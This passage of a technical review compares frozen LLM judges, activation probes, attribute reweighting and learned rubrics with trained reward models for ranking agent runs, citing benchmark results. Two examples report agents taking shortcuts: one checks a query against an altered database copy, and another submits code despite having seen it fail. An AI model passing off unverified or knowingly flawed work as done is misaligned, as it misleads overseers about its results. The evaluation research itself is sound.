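1. The prompt asks for a score for each run on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters, so that each one is a single token.
2. The program computes the expected score from the probabilities of all 20 levels.
3. It repeats the evaluation, eight times by default, and averages the results.
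4. It does this for three separate criteria: whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the final output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.
5. It converts the averages into preferences and uses them in a tournament.

In a single evaluation, the expected score of a run is

$$s=\sum_{j=1}^{20} j\,p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the judge gives to level $j$. The run's overall score is the average of $s$ over all the repeats and criteria.

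Suppose Plan A's run has the expected score of 15.4 from the earlier example, while the judge assigns Plan C's run a 70% probability of scoring 15 and a 30% probability of scoring 14, for an expected score of 14.7. A standard judge would return 15 for both. The expected scores become 0.758 and 0.721 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap into a preference for Plan A of σ(0.037) = 0.509. Because the rescaled gap cannot exceed 1, even the highest possible score against the lowest gives a preference of only 73%. The preference is useful for ranking plans, but it isn't the probability that Plan A is better.

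The tournament starts with the random ring described earlier, in which each candidate meets its two neighbours. The $k$ candidates with the highest average preference become pivots. Every other candidate then meets every pivot, and the pivots meet one another. For $N$ candidates, the number of comparisons is at most

$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2},$$

and somewhat lower in practice, because the program skips pairs that have already met in the ring. With 20 candidates and three pivots, the limit is 74, against 190 for all pairs. With four candidates there is almost nothing to save: the tournament needs five or six comparisons, and there are only six pairs. Each comparison takes 24 judge calls at the default settings (eight repeats of three criteria), so ranking four plans this way would take 120 to 144 calls. Scoring each plan once takes four.

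Many of those comparisons add little. Kwok and colleagues collected 20 runs per task on Terminal-Bench, where a random run succeeded 52.6% of the time. Their baseline, *V1* (2026), uses a Swiss-system tournament to concentrate on the most uncertain pairs. It raised success by 12 points, to 64.6%, with 1,400 comparisons in total. The pivot tournament reached 66.2% with 4,723. Comparing all 13,111 pairs gave 67.4%, less than three points above *V1* with about 11,700 more comparisons.

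### How much each part helps

Kwok and colleagues measured each part separately with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Each test pair had one success and one failure from a set of 200 Terminal-Bench runs. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 scoring token to 20 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| From one criterion to the average of three | 75.2 to 76.4 | 78.3 |

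These gains overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. The range in the table is about five points, from 73.1% to 78.3%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but even at 78.3%, more than one comparison in five is still wrong.

The effect on ties is much larger. Averaging 16 evaluations cut the standard judge's tie rate from 27% to 5.5%. Expected scores produced no ties, and a single evaluation using an expected score was about as accurate as the average of 16 standard evaluations.

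One pair of runs shows how expected scores break ties. The task was to speed up a database query without changing its output. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. In the failed run, it gave up waiting, made a copy of the database with added indexes, and checked its new query against results from the copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified this flaw but described it as minor. Over 100 evaluations on a five-level scale, the standard judge rated the successful run higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With expected scores on the same scale, the successful run ranked higher 69 times and the failed run 31 times. With 20 levels, the split was 77 to 23.

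Going from 12 to 77 correct choices exaggerates the benefit. Breaking the standard judge's 88 ties at random would already have given it about 56 correct choices, so the fair comparison is 56 against 77. The standard judge also never preferred the wrong run in this example, while the finer reading did so 23 times. If the method always names a winner, developers lose the ties that warn them when a judge is unsure.

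Many of the strongest models don't reveal token probabilities, so the method can't use those models directly. Kwok and colleagues get around this by having GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs, which Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads to supply the probabilities. With one evaluation, this was right on 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. With 16 evaluations, the lead shrank to 2.1 points (81.2% against 79.1%). Gemini 2.5 Flash alone was right on 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16, so GPT-5.5's analysis helped, as did the finer-grained scores from token probabilities.

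### Choosing among finished runs

Higher pairwise accuracy led to better selections. On Terminal-Bench 2, Kwok and colleagues sampled five runs per task from GPT-5.5. A single run succeeded 83.1% of the time, selection raised this to 86.5%, and an oracle would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, they took one run from each of three models. The average success rate was 76.1%, selection raised it to 78.2%, and an oracle would have reached 84.4%. Selection captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench 2 and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated patient-records system, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

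The gain on software repair is smaller when measured against the best model in the pool. Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8% of the tasks, so running three models and judging the results added only 1.4 points, or seven tasks.

The 78.2% is also very close to Scout's 78.0%, but the two verifiers chose from different pools. Rahman and colleagues took their candidates from an earlier release of LLM-as-a-Verifier, in which Kwok, Li and colleagues had used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 for software repair. The later paper replaced Opus 4.6 with MiniMax M2.5. The three models' leaderboard scores average about 76.1% in both pools, so each verifier gained roughly two points, and neither has a meaningful lead.

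The Terminal-Bench pools differ more. The earlier one has five runs per task by Opus 4.6, and the later one has five by GPT-5.5 in a different agent framework, so Scout's 90.2% can't be compared with 86.5%. On the older pools that Scout used, LLM-as-a-Verifier reportedly reached 86.4% on Terminal-Bench and 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified. If so, Scout was ahead by three or four tasks out of 89 on Terminal-Bench and by one out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its 86.4% is higher than the 84.3% that Rahman and colleagues got from the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their comparison probably understates what a frozen judge can do.

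Kwok and colleagues also had frozen judges choose among proposed actions at every step, which is closer to ranking plans. Increasing the number of proposed actions from one to nine raised success from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. By contrast, success fell when Zou and colleagues had their trained score-only verifier choose at every step. The agents and tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that comparing actions at every step can help when the judge is good enough.

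### A frozen model against trained specialists

The best evidence that a frozen model can beat trained reward models comes from robotics. Kwok and colleagues took 500 pairs of videos from RoboRewardBench. In each pair, two attempts follow the same instruction and one makes more progress. The frozen judge was Qwen 3.6 35B, which accepts images as well as text.

| Evaluator | Training on robot data | Pairwise accuracy (%) |
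|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, expected score, 8 repeats | None | 87.4 |
| RoboReward-8B | About 45,000 episodes | 81.4 |
| Robometer-4B | About 1 million comparisons | 78.8 |
| TOPReward, using Qwen 3.6 | None | 74.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, discrete score | None | 70.8 |

The same frozen model ranks first or last depending on how the developer reads its output. Testing only the discrete judge would have shown trained reward models ahead by 8 to 11 points.

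With a single evaluation, the frozen model scored 81.5%, level with RoboReward-8B. The rest of its lead came from repeating the evaluation. Trained models can benefit from similar methods. When Kwok and colleagues applied expected scores and eight repeats to RoboReward-8B, its average error against human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. They did not report pairwise accuracy for that combination, so it's unclear how much of the six-point gap would remain if both models were evaluated in the same way. The frozen model is also more than four times as large. Still, both specialists were trained on far more than a few thousand judgements, and neither outscored the frozen model.

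### Plan-RewardBench

In Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues compared 12 prompted models with nine reward models on the same 1,171 pairs of trajectories. The pairs fall into four families. In complex planning (484 pairs), the agent must break a request into steps and carry them out with tools. In error recovery (361), a tool fails along the way. In tool irrelevance (275), the available tools don't help or the needed one is missing. In safety refusal (51), the agent should decline part of the request.

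The tasks came from Toucan, a collection of tool-use tasks with real tool responses. Several models attempted each task, and their unaltered attempts make up 70% of the trajectories. Another 22% are altered versions, including strong runs with one small flaw edited in. The remaining 8% contain faults inserted by rule, such as a changed budget or a failed call repeated unchanged. Wang and colleagues matched the two trajectories in each pair for length and style, so a verifier could not score well by picking the longer one.

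Two AI judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, supplied the labels by scoring trajectories from 1 to 5 on a rubric for each family. Each trajectory's score was the median of three judgements. Large disagreements and ties went to a further review, and Wang and colleagues discarded cases that stayed unclear. The benchmark includes only pairs that passed a final check, which compared the two trajectories directly.

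Two people then independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.86 for refusal, 0.81 for tool irrelevance, 0.75 for recovery and 0.71 for planning. These figures show that people can agree on the answers, but they don't measure how often people agreed with the AI labels. The final check probably removed some pairs that large judges find hard, which would favour prompted judges somewhat.

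The table shows selected results in percent. The planning column averages the benchmark's four planning groups, and the next column shows the hardest group, in which the user sends several messages.

| Evaluator | Overall | Planning | Hard multi-turn planning | Recovery | Refusal | Tool irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, prompted | 70.0 | 74.1 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 69.1 | 65.6 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 |
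| GPT-5, prompted | 68.5 | 64.0 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 67.4 | 71.4 | 60.2 | 68.7 | 57.4 | 60.3 |
| Inf-ORM, 70B reward model | 69.2 | 72.3 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 |
| InternLM2, 7B reward model | 67.0 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B reward model | 66.5 | 66.9 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 |

The best prompted judge scored 69.96% and the best reward model 69.21%, but this lead means little. The overall score gives the 51 refusal pairs the same weight as the 361 recovery pairs, so three more correct answers on refusal pairs would have put the 70-billion-parameter reward model first.

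On planning alone, the ranking changes a good deal. The prompted 4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter reward model both beat GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash by more than five points. On hard multi-turn planning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did no better than guessing. They were much stronger on refusal, where the reward models were close to chance. A developer who picks a frozen judge for its general reputation could end up with a poor judge of plans.

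The reward models in this comparison were general ones, not trained on agents' plans, so the results don't test a small specialist. They show that a general reward model and a general prompted model are about equally good at this work, and that neither is very good. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on a few thousand pairs like these might change this result, but Wang and colleagues did not try it.

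An agent made four attempts at each task in a function-calling benchmark, and each model selected one. Selecting at random scored 49.3, and an oracle that always selected the best attempt scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus, the prompted judge, scored 55.1, and a Skywork-V2 reward model scored 52.1. The judge's gain over random selection was about twice the reward model's, although the two differ by only 3.5 points in pairwise accuracy.

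The judges' mistakes follow a few patterns:

- When a user changes a request partway through, weak judges often prefer the agent that completed the original version.
- Judges reward unnecessary tool calls over a short, direct answer. In the export repair, the same habit might favour Plan D, which does the most work.
- They give credit for retrying after an error even if the agent repeats exactly the call that failed.
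- They prefer an agent that declines a harmful request for lack of tools to one that declines it on principle.
- After a long series of helpful turns, they often overlook a safety violation at the end.

Long inputs also reduce accuracy. Evaluators were fairly steady under 4,000 tokens, but several fell below chance beyond 32,000. Prompted judges declined most steeply, probably because they must read both trajectories at once. When length is measured in turns, however, prompted judges did better than scalar reward models, averaging 65.8% against 52.0% on trajectories with more than 30 turns. The longest inputs are also rare, since no single trajectory in the benchmark exceeds 30,000 tokens, and four short repair plans would avoid the problem.

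### Giving the judge less to decide

Another way to improve a frozen judge is to break the decision into small questions and answer as many as possible with ordinary code. *ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) tested this on Gaia2, a set of tasks on a simulated phone with email, messages and a calendar. Human annotators had listed the actions that solve each task, leaving out steps that only look something up.

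The verifier first checks that the agent used each tool the same number of times as the reference solution. It then matches the actions one by one. Code checks the order and timing of the actions and compares details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. The frozen model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers only narrow questions, such as whether two messages have the same meaning.

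The baseline gave the same model all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. On 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures, the single prompt matched the human labels 72% of the time and the structured verifier 98%. Only 53% of the runs that the single prompt accepted had really succeeded, compared with 99% for the structured verifier. The single prompt's precision and recall imply that about 31% of the runs were successes, so its 72% is only slightly better than the roughly 69% it would have scored by rejecting every run.

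The improvement depends on the reference solutions, which are another kind of human label. The tasks are also designed to have only one correct set of actions. A fault report for a crashing export tool has no reference solution, and several different repairs might work.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a reference. It uses a frozen model in six roles. One role reads the task description and lists the conditions that a solution must meet, without seeing the agent's work. Others propose a test for each condition, run it in a copy of the agent's final environment, and review the evidence. A fixed program, rather than the model, then gives the run one of five verdicts, from "refuted" to "verified".

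The test used 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with five runs each. All five runs had passed on 50 tasks and all five had failed on three, so the choice of run could affect the result only on the other 36.

| Selector | Model | Correct, all 89 tasks | Correct, 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, scores written as text | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, token probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 78 | About 28 |
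| Agent-as-a-Verifier, executed checks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Oracle | | 86 | 36 |

With the same model, running checks solved six more tasks than scoring the record. Its lead over the better version of LLM-as-a-Verifier is only two tasks, and that may be due to a generous scoring rule. Sun and colleagues counted a task as correct if any of the top-ranked runs had passed. Five verdicts and a simple tie-break will often leave several runs tied for first, and a developer would then have to pick one without knowing which had passed.

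The explanation given for the weaker result for text scores is that 77% of them lie between 0.45 and 0.55. If these scores are the tournament's average preferences, much of the bunching comes from the formula, which can't produce values outside 0.27 to 0.73. The selection results are better evidence that the scores were poor. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports a single-attempt success rate of 82.7% for one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same benchmark, or about 74 of 89 tasks. If the runs in this pool were typical of that version, selecting by GPT-5.6 Luna's text scores did no better than selecting at random.

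Executed checks can also find mistakes that a benchmark's own tests miss. One task asked for a fast function that returns a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The agent's code passed the official tests, which used only one ordinary random matrix of each size. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix with very large entries for which the answer was wrong. The agent had seen a similar failure in its own testing and submitted the code anyway. A reward model trained on the official results would have learned to treat this run as a success.

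Runs took about ten times as long when Sun and colleagues had the verifier check an agent's work in progress. The checks also require a finished result, so they can't be used to judge four plans before anyone carries them out. But the list of conditions comes from the task description alone. For the export repair, it might require that every order appear in the file and that no date be invented. A frozen judge could compare each plan with that list and reject Plans B and C, although Sun and colleagues did not test this use.

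### New models without new labels

A developer can improve a frozen judge whenever a better model comes out by changing the model's name and perhaps adjusting the prompt, while a trained verifier stays tied to the model it started from. For example, GPT-5.5's analyses raised accuracy on the same pairs to 80.1%, from 74.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts can also carry over between models. *ARE* reports that precision remained satisfactory when prompts tuned for Llama 3.3 70B were used with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

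Switching to a different judge does not always improve results. GPT-5 did worse on planning than a prompted model with 4 billion parameters, and selecting runs by GPT-5.6 Luna's text scores yielded fewer correct ones than selecting by DeepSeek-V4-Flash's token probabilities. A developer would need to test the new judge on some labelled pairs from the task before switching, so even a frozen judge requires a few labels in practice. A trained verifier can also be updated, by training a newer small model on the same labels. The frozen judge's advantage here is that an upgrade takes an afternoon of testing instead of another training run.

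## The case for fitting a few parameters on top of a frozen model

A developer who needs some labelled pairs to check a new judge could also use them to improve it. One way is to freeze the model's weights and train only a handful to a few thousand new parameters that turn its output into a verdict. The argument for this is that a large model already encodes most of what it needs to compare two plans. A few thousand labels can't add much to that, but they may be enough to correct how its output is interpreted.

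### Reading activations instead of verdicts

A probe works like the scalar head of a reward model, except that the layers below it stay frozen. Researchers can also prompt the frozen model to compare two candidates, so that its activations already reflect a comparison.

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, build their probe from pairs of prompts. For the export repair, both prompts would show Plans A and C. One would end by stating that the better plan is Choice 1, and the other that it is Choice 2. The method then works as follows:

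1. Run the frozen model on both prompts and save the activations at the final token, $h_1$ and $h_2$.
2. Subtract from each vector the average for all prompts with the same ending. This removes the effect of the words "1" and "2" themselves.
3. Subtract one vector from the other, so that whatever the two prompts have in common largely cancels out.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the differences, using the labels:

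$$P(\text{Choice 1 is better}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (\tilde h_1 - \tilde h_2)\big).$$

Here $\tilde h$ is a vector after step 2. The model has 2,560 activations per token, so $w$ has 2,560 weights. Each pair takes two passes through the model, the same number as running a prompt in both orders, without generating any text.

Maiya and colleagues also tried a version without labels, which uses the direction along which the differences vary most. It beat ordinary prompting for every model they tested except the smallest, which has 0.5 billion parameters. Within a model family, a small model read this way almost always beat a much larger prompted one. Some of the apparent gap between small and large judges therefore comes from how developers read them. A developer would still need a few labels to tell which end of the direction means "better".

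With 5,000 labelled examples, the probes improved further. Maiya and colleagues compared them with fine-tuned versions of the same Gemma 2 models, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on judging text quality and common-sense reasoning. The probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning at every size. The lead was larger on text quality, where the labels are more subjective. The researchers expect fine-tuning to overtake probes with enough labels, but did not measure how many that would take.

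### A benchmark designed to mislead

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested probes on 50 frozen judges. Their main probe applies the model's own output matrix to the activations at each layer to get a provisional verdict, then averages that verdict over both orderings of the answers. A logistic regression learns one weight per layer and a constant, so a model with 40 layers needs only 41 new parameters. A second version uses the activations directly, after compressing them to 48 numbers.

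In the adversarial part of LLMBar, the wrong answers look better than the right ones, and averaging over both answer orders lowered the judges' accuracy to 45.6%. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part. On the adversarial pairs, the 41-number probe was right 75.8% of the time, and the probe that reads activations directly reached 84.6%.

However, always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so a probe could do well here by learning to prefer short answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram checked for this in two ways. First, they removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, from the activations before fitting the probe. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, while a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%. Second, they compared the two methods on a subset of pairs balanced for length, where the probe scored 68.4% and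 the verdicts 48.2%. This gain of about 20 points is roughly half the 39 points in the headline comparison, but still large for so few parameters.

They also edited activations while the judges were running. In the median judge, copying in activations from a run with the answers swapped could change the verdict starting 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict became readable only at 91%. They could find and remove the direction that carries length bias, but this alone did not bring the verdicts any closer to the human labels. They still needed labels to find the useful signal.

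### Where probes help and where they don't

The table gives the 50 judges' average accuracy, in percent, on all eight benchmarks. The first column of numbers is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe on layer verdicts | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
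| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

On the last four benchmarks, the smaller probe beat the verdict by less than 1.5 points or did worse than it. The probe helped most where length predicts the label, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks between length-only accuracy and the probe's gain over the raw verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when length alone predicts at least about 75% of the labels, and otherwise averaging the two orders.

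A developer can run that check on labelled plans before building anything else. But a high score is a warning, because a probe fitted to those plans may learn to rely on length. A probe also needs labels from the kind of pairs it will be used on. When Mukherjee and Sitaram moved a probe from LLMBar to RewardBench 2, it lost 29 points.

JudgeBench may be the most relevant row for repair plans, because many of its pairs differ in whether the answer is correct. Neither probe recovered much there. A probe can't recover information that the model never computed, and the model may never have computed the chance that Plan D breaks two other reports.

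It is also unclear whether probes help when a judge scores one plan at a time, as GRASP's does. On two sets of answers in Indian languages, scored one at a time, the probe did no better than the judge's own score. But each set had only 80 human scores, and neither the probe's scores nor the judge's had much correlation with them, so the test is weak evidence.

### Probing and fine-tuning with the same labels

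Mukherjee and Sitaram used the same 3,349 human labels to train a 41-number probe and to fully fine-tune a 24-billion-parameter judge, Mistral-Small-24B. On 590 held-out pairs, the probe scored 75.3%, the untouched judge 70.0% and the fine-tuned judge 65.9%. The probe's lead over the untouched judge is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 8.3 points.

The fine-tuned judge's poor result is less informative. Nearly all of its loss came from safety pairs, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. On the remaining pairs, it scored 71.5%, compared with 69.0% for the untouched judge and 78.1% for the probe. Training mainly changed the judge's format, from almost never answering in the required form to always doing so. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a standard recipe with no tuning and caution that a well-tuned one might avoid the drop. They do not claim that probes beat fine-tuning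 in general.

Their own results with LoRA support that caution. Across four judges and three benchmarks, with 256 labels, average accuracy was 55.0% for the unmodified judges, 63.4% with the probe and 72.4% with LoRA. On the safety pairs, the probe lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 59.2%, while LoRA raised it to 75.3%. Fitting only a few parameters makes overfitting a small set of labels less likely, but it also limits how much the labels can change the judgments.

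### Asking narrower questions

Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies don't provide for many of the strongest models. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, describe a method that needs only the model's answers. They ask a frozen judge which of two responses has more of a given attribute, such as clarity, verification or factual accuracy, and repeat this for 87 attributes. Each question runs in both orders. The answer counts as +1 if both runs name response A, −1 if both name response B, and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then predicts the preferred response:

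$$P(A \text{ is better}) = \sigma(b + w \cdot d),$$

where $d$ is the list of 87 answers, $w$ holds one weight for each attribute and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the weights to a judge's own verdicts shows which attributes best predict its choices. Fitting them to human or other reference labels gives a new verdict from the same answers, which Cao and colleagues call reweighting.

Here is how it might work for Plans A and C, with three attributes and $b = 0$:

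| Attribute | Plan with more of it | $d$ | Weight fitted to the judge's verdicts | Weight fitted to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A | +1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Groundedness | A | +1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Conciseness | C | −1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

With the first set of weights, the total is −0.4 and Plan A has a 40% chance of being better, so the judge picks Plan C. With the second set, the judge's answers about the two plans are the same, but the total is 1.3 and the chance rises to 79%.

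The method makes sense if judges mostly agree on the attributes and differ in how much each one matters. Cao and colleagues found some support for this. Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. But that figure includes only the roughly 22% of comparisons on which both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Reweighting also can't correct a judge that gets the attributes themselves wrong, and agreement was much lower on those that matter for a repair plan, at 68.4% for strategy quality, 66.0% for final-answer correctness and 64.2% for factual accuracy.

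Across 21 judges and 17 datasets, reweighting raised average accuracy from 66.48% to 71.97%, and every judge improved. RM-Bench inflates the gain because Cao and colleagues used only pairs from it in which a plain response beats a heavily formatted one, so the weights could learn to penalise formatting. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points.

Reweighting lowered average accuracy on JudgeBench from 73.22% to 70.86%, and some of the best judges lost far more. Kimi-K3 dropped from 93.5% to 80.5% and Qwen3.5-27B from 88.3% to 79.2%. Reweighting uses only the 87 attribute answers and discards the judge's original verdict, which loses useful information when that verdict is already good. Without reweighting, these judges also score far above the 54.5% that Mukherjee and Sitaram measured for their 50 judges on JudgeBench. The samples differ, but on questions of correctness, switching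 to a better model probably helps more than reweighting a weak model's answers.

The method requires many model calls. With 87 attributes in both orders, each pair takes 174 calls, so comparing all six pairs of the four repair plans would take 1,044. A version with only the six most heavily weighted attributes needs 12 calls per pair and loses little accuracy (73.26% with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 74.29% for all 87). But choosing those six first required the answers for all 87 on the training pairs, which takes about 371,000 calls for a dataset with 2,131 training pairs.

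### Small and large models with equal labels

Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the judges with LoRA on the same labels, which gives an unusually direct comparison of size and training. The table shows percent accuracy on 11,765 held-out pairs. Llama 4 Scout is a general model with 109 billion parameters and is unrelated to the verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained.

| Model | Untouched | Fine-tuned, 4,352 labels | Reweighted, 4,352 labels | Fine-tuned, 35,156 labels | Reweighted, 35,156 labels |
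|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 65.70 | 67.78 | 72.94 | 69.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 66.43 | 70.80 | 73.50 | 71.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 70.96 | 72.46 | 75.65 | 74.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.91 | 64.81 | 70.16 | 68.48 | 72.04 |

With 4,352 labels, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored about five points below the untouched 27-billion-parameter one. Reweighting did better than fine-tuning for all four models, and it brought the 9-billion-parameter model level with the untouched 27-billion-parameter one. With 35,156 labels, fine-tuning did better than reweighting for the three Qwen models, and the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored about two points above the untouched 27-billion-parameter one. It also matched Kimi-K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose 72.70% was the highest score among the 21 untouched judges.

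The label counts are totals over 17 datasets. Cao and colleagues describe both methods as fitted separately to each dataset, so each fit uses 256 labels under the smaller budget and a median of 2,131 under the larger one. A developer with a few thousand labels for one kind of task is therefore closer to the right-hand side of the table, where the small fine-tuned model does well.

When Qwen3.5-27B was also given all the labels, it reached 74.29% by reweighting and 75.65% by fine-tuning, both above the 4-billion-parameter model's 72.94%. With the better method for each model, the larger model's lead shrank from 4.7 points with the small label budget to 2.7 points with all the labels.

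One weakness of these figures is that each fine-tuning result comes from a single run. Another is that the untouched 4-billion-parameter model scored only 33.7% on a set of 1,000 summary pairs, far below chance. Cao and colleagues count unreadable verdicts as errors, so the model may often have failed to give its answer in the right form. Reweighting raised that score to 61.1%, and this increase accounts for 2.3 points of reweighting's overall 5.7-point gain with all the labels. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may have the same cause.

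The fine-tuned models also differ from the reward models described earlier. Maiya and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Mukherjee and Sitaram (in their 24-billion-parameter test) all trained a model to produce a verdict, rather than training a scalar head with the Bradley–Terry loss. Training a scalar head wouldn't use any labels to teach the model a format, so a small reward model trained this way might do better with the same labels.

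### Turning labels into a better prompt

Labels can also improve the prompt itself. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had more success using labels to write a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply, than including labelled pairs as examples. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered the average accuracy of all three judges they tested.

For each labelled pair, a frozen model writes criteria that explain why the preferred answer is better. It then judges the same pair using those criteria and, if it picks the wrong answer, revises them, up to ten times. After every ten pairs, a program selects a set of criteria that overlap as little as possible in meaning. The process stops when new pairs add almost nothing, which happened after 70 pairs and left about 60 criteria. The model then groups these under five headings. The table shows average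 accuracy on four benchmarks, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 81.84 | 82.47 | 86.33 |
| Five labelled examples | 79.32 | 81.49 | 85.15 |
| Expert-written (Arena-Hard) | 82.25 | 82.92 | 87.77 |
| Rubric learned from 70 pairs | 84.60 | 86.26 | 88.85 |

The learned rubric improved every judge by 2.5 to 3.8 points, and with it, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter model without a rubric. Part of that gain is possible without labels, since the expert-written prompt also helped, especially with Claude Sonnet 4. The rubric works best with several votes on each pair, so it takes more compute than a reward model that processes each answer once.

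Most of the improvement came from writing down criteria at all, but checking them against the labels also helped. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B scored 75.55% without a rubric, 79.84% with criteria it wrote in one attempt, and 82.27% with the full procedure.

Xie and colleagues stress that their 8-billion-parameter judge beat a trained reward model of the same size, which averaged 81.98% after training on 26 million pairs. But another 8-billion-parameter reward model in their comparison averaged 90.93%, more than Claude Sonnet 4 with the learned rubric. Small trained models can therefore judge chat answers very well when they have enormous training sets. A developer with a few thousand labels can't train a model that way, but might be able to start from one of these models and train it further.

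Rubrics also require fewer questions than reweighting, which needs the judge to answer a separate question about each attribute. Cao and colleagues turned each judge's six most important attributes into a rubric. With Qwen3.5-27B, this scored 73.33%, essentially the same as reweighting those six attributes. For the other three judges, reweighting scored 1.8 to 2.8 points higher. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the Qwen judges, may be better at following a rubric.

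### What makes a comparison fair

If a small verifier gets labels for training, a large judge should get the same labels for its rubric, probe or attribute weights. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the value of training a small model from the value of having labels. Rahman and colleagues, for example, gave their training labels only to Scout, so their results show that Scout was the better verifier as used, but not that training a 4-billion-parameter model was the best use of those labels.

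The label budget should also include labels used to pick the best of ten prompts, choose which layer to probe, set a threshold or select six attributes out of 87. A developer could allot the same 2,000 labelled pairs to each method, divide them between fitting and tuning as suits that method, and test all the methods on pairs that none of them has used.

Two judges trained on the same number of labels can need different amounts of compute to run. A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model can judge a pair in one call, while a reweighted 27-billion-parameter judge needs 174 calls to gain 1.35 points over it. If a verifier has to run at every step of an agent's work, the small model could be the better choice because it needs less compute, even though it is less accurate.

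### From chat answers to agents' plans

The tests of probes, reweighting and learned rubrics described here used chat answers, summaries, short stories, and reasoning and coding questions, not agents' trajectories or plans. The closest evidence from agents comes from Pan and colleagues, who trained on 2,636 software-repair runs and got better selection from LoRA than from full fine-tuning. This fits the idea that one should train fewer parameters when there are few labels, but LoRA still involves training far more parameters than a probe does.

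Fitting a few parameters would be easy to test on agents. The method from Kwok and colleagues already scores each run on three criteria and weights them equally. Fitting those weights to labelled runs would mean learning just three numbers, and the calls to the judge would stay the same. Equal weights already did better than any single criterion, so weights that reflect which criterion best predicts success may do better still.

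Some of the errors Wang and colleagues found on Plan-RewardBench also look correctable this way. A rubric learned from labelled trajectories could keep a judge from rewarding unnecessary tool calls or exact repeats of a failed one. For the export repair, labels might lead a judge to give testing more weight, which favours Plan A over Plan C. Rejecting Plan D for the right reason is harder, because the judge would have to recognise that other reports depend on the export module, and neither the fault report nor the plan mentions them.

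## How accuracy grows with the number of judgements

Researchers use a learning curve to estimate how many judgements a small trained model needs to match a frozen judge, and how much accuracy another thousand would add. They train the same model on larger and larger samples and test each version on the same held-out pairs.

### The first curves

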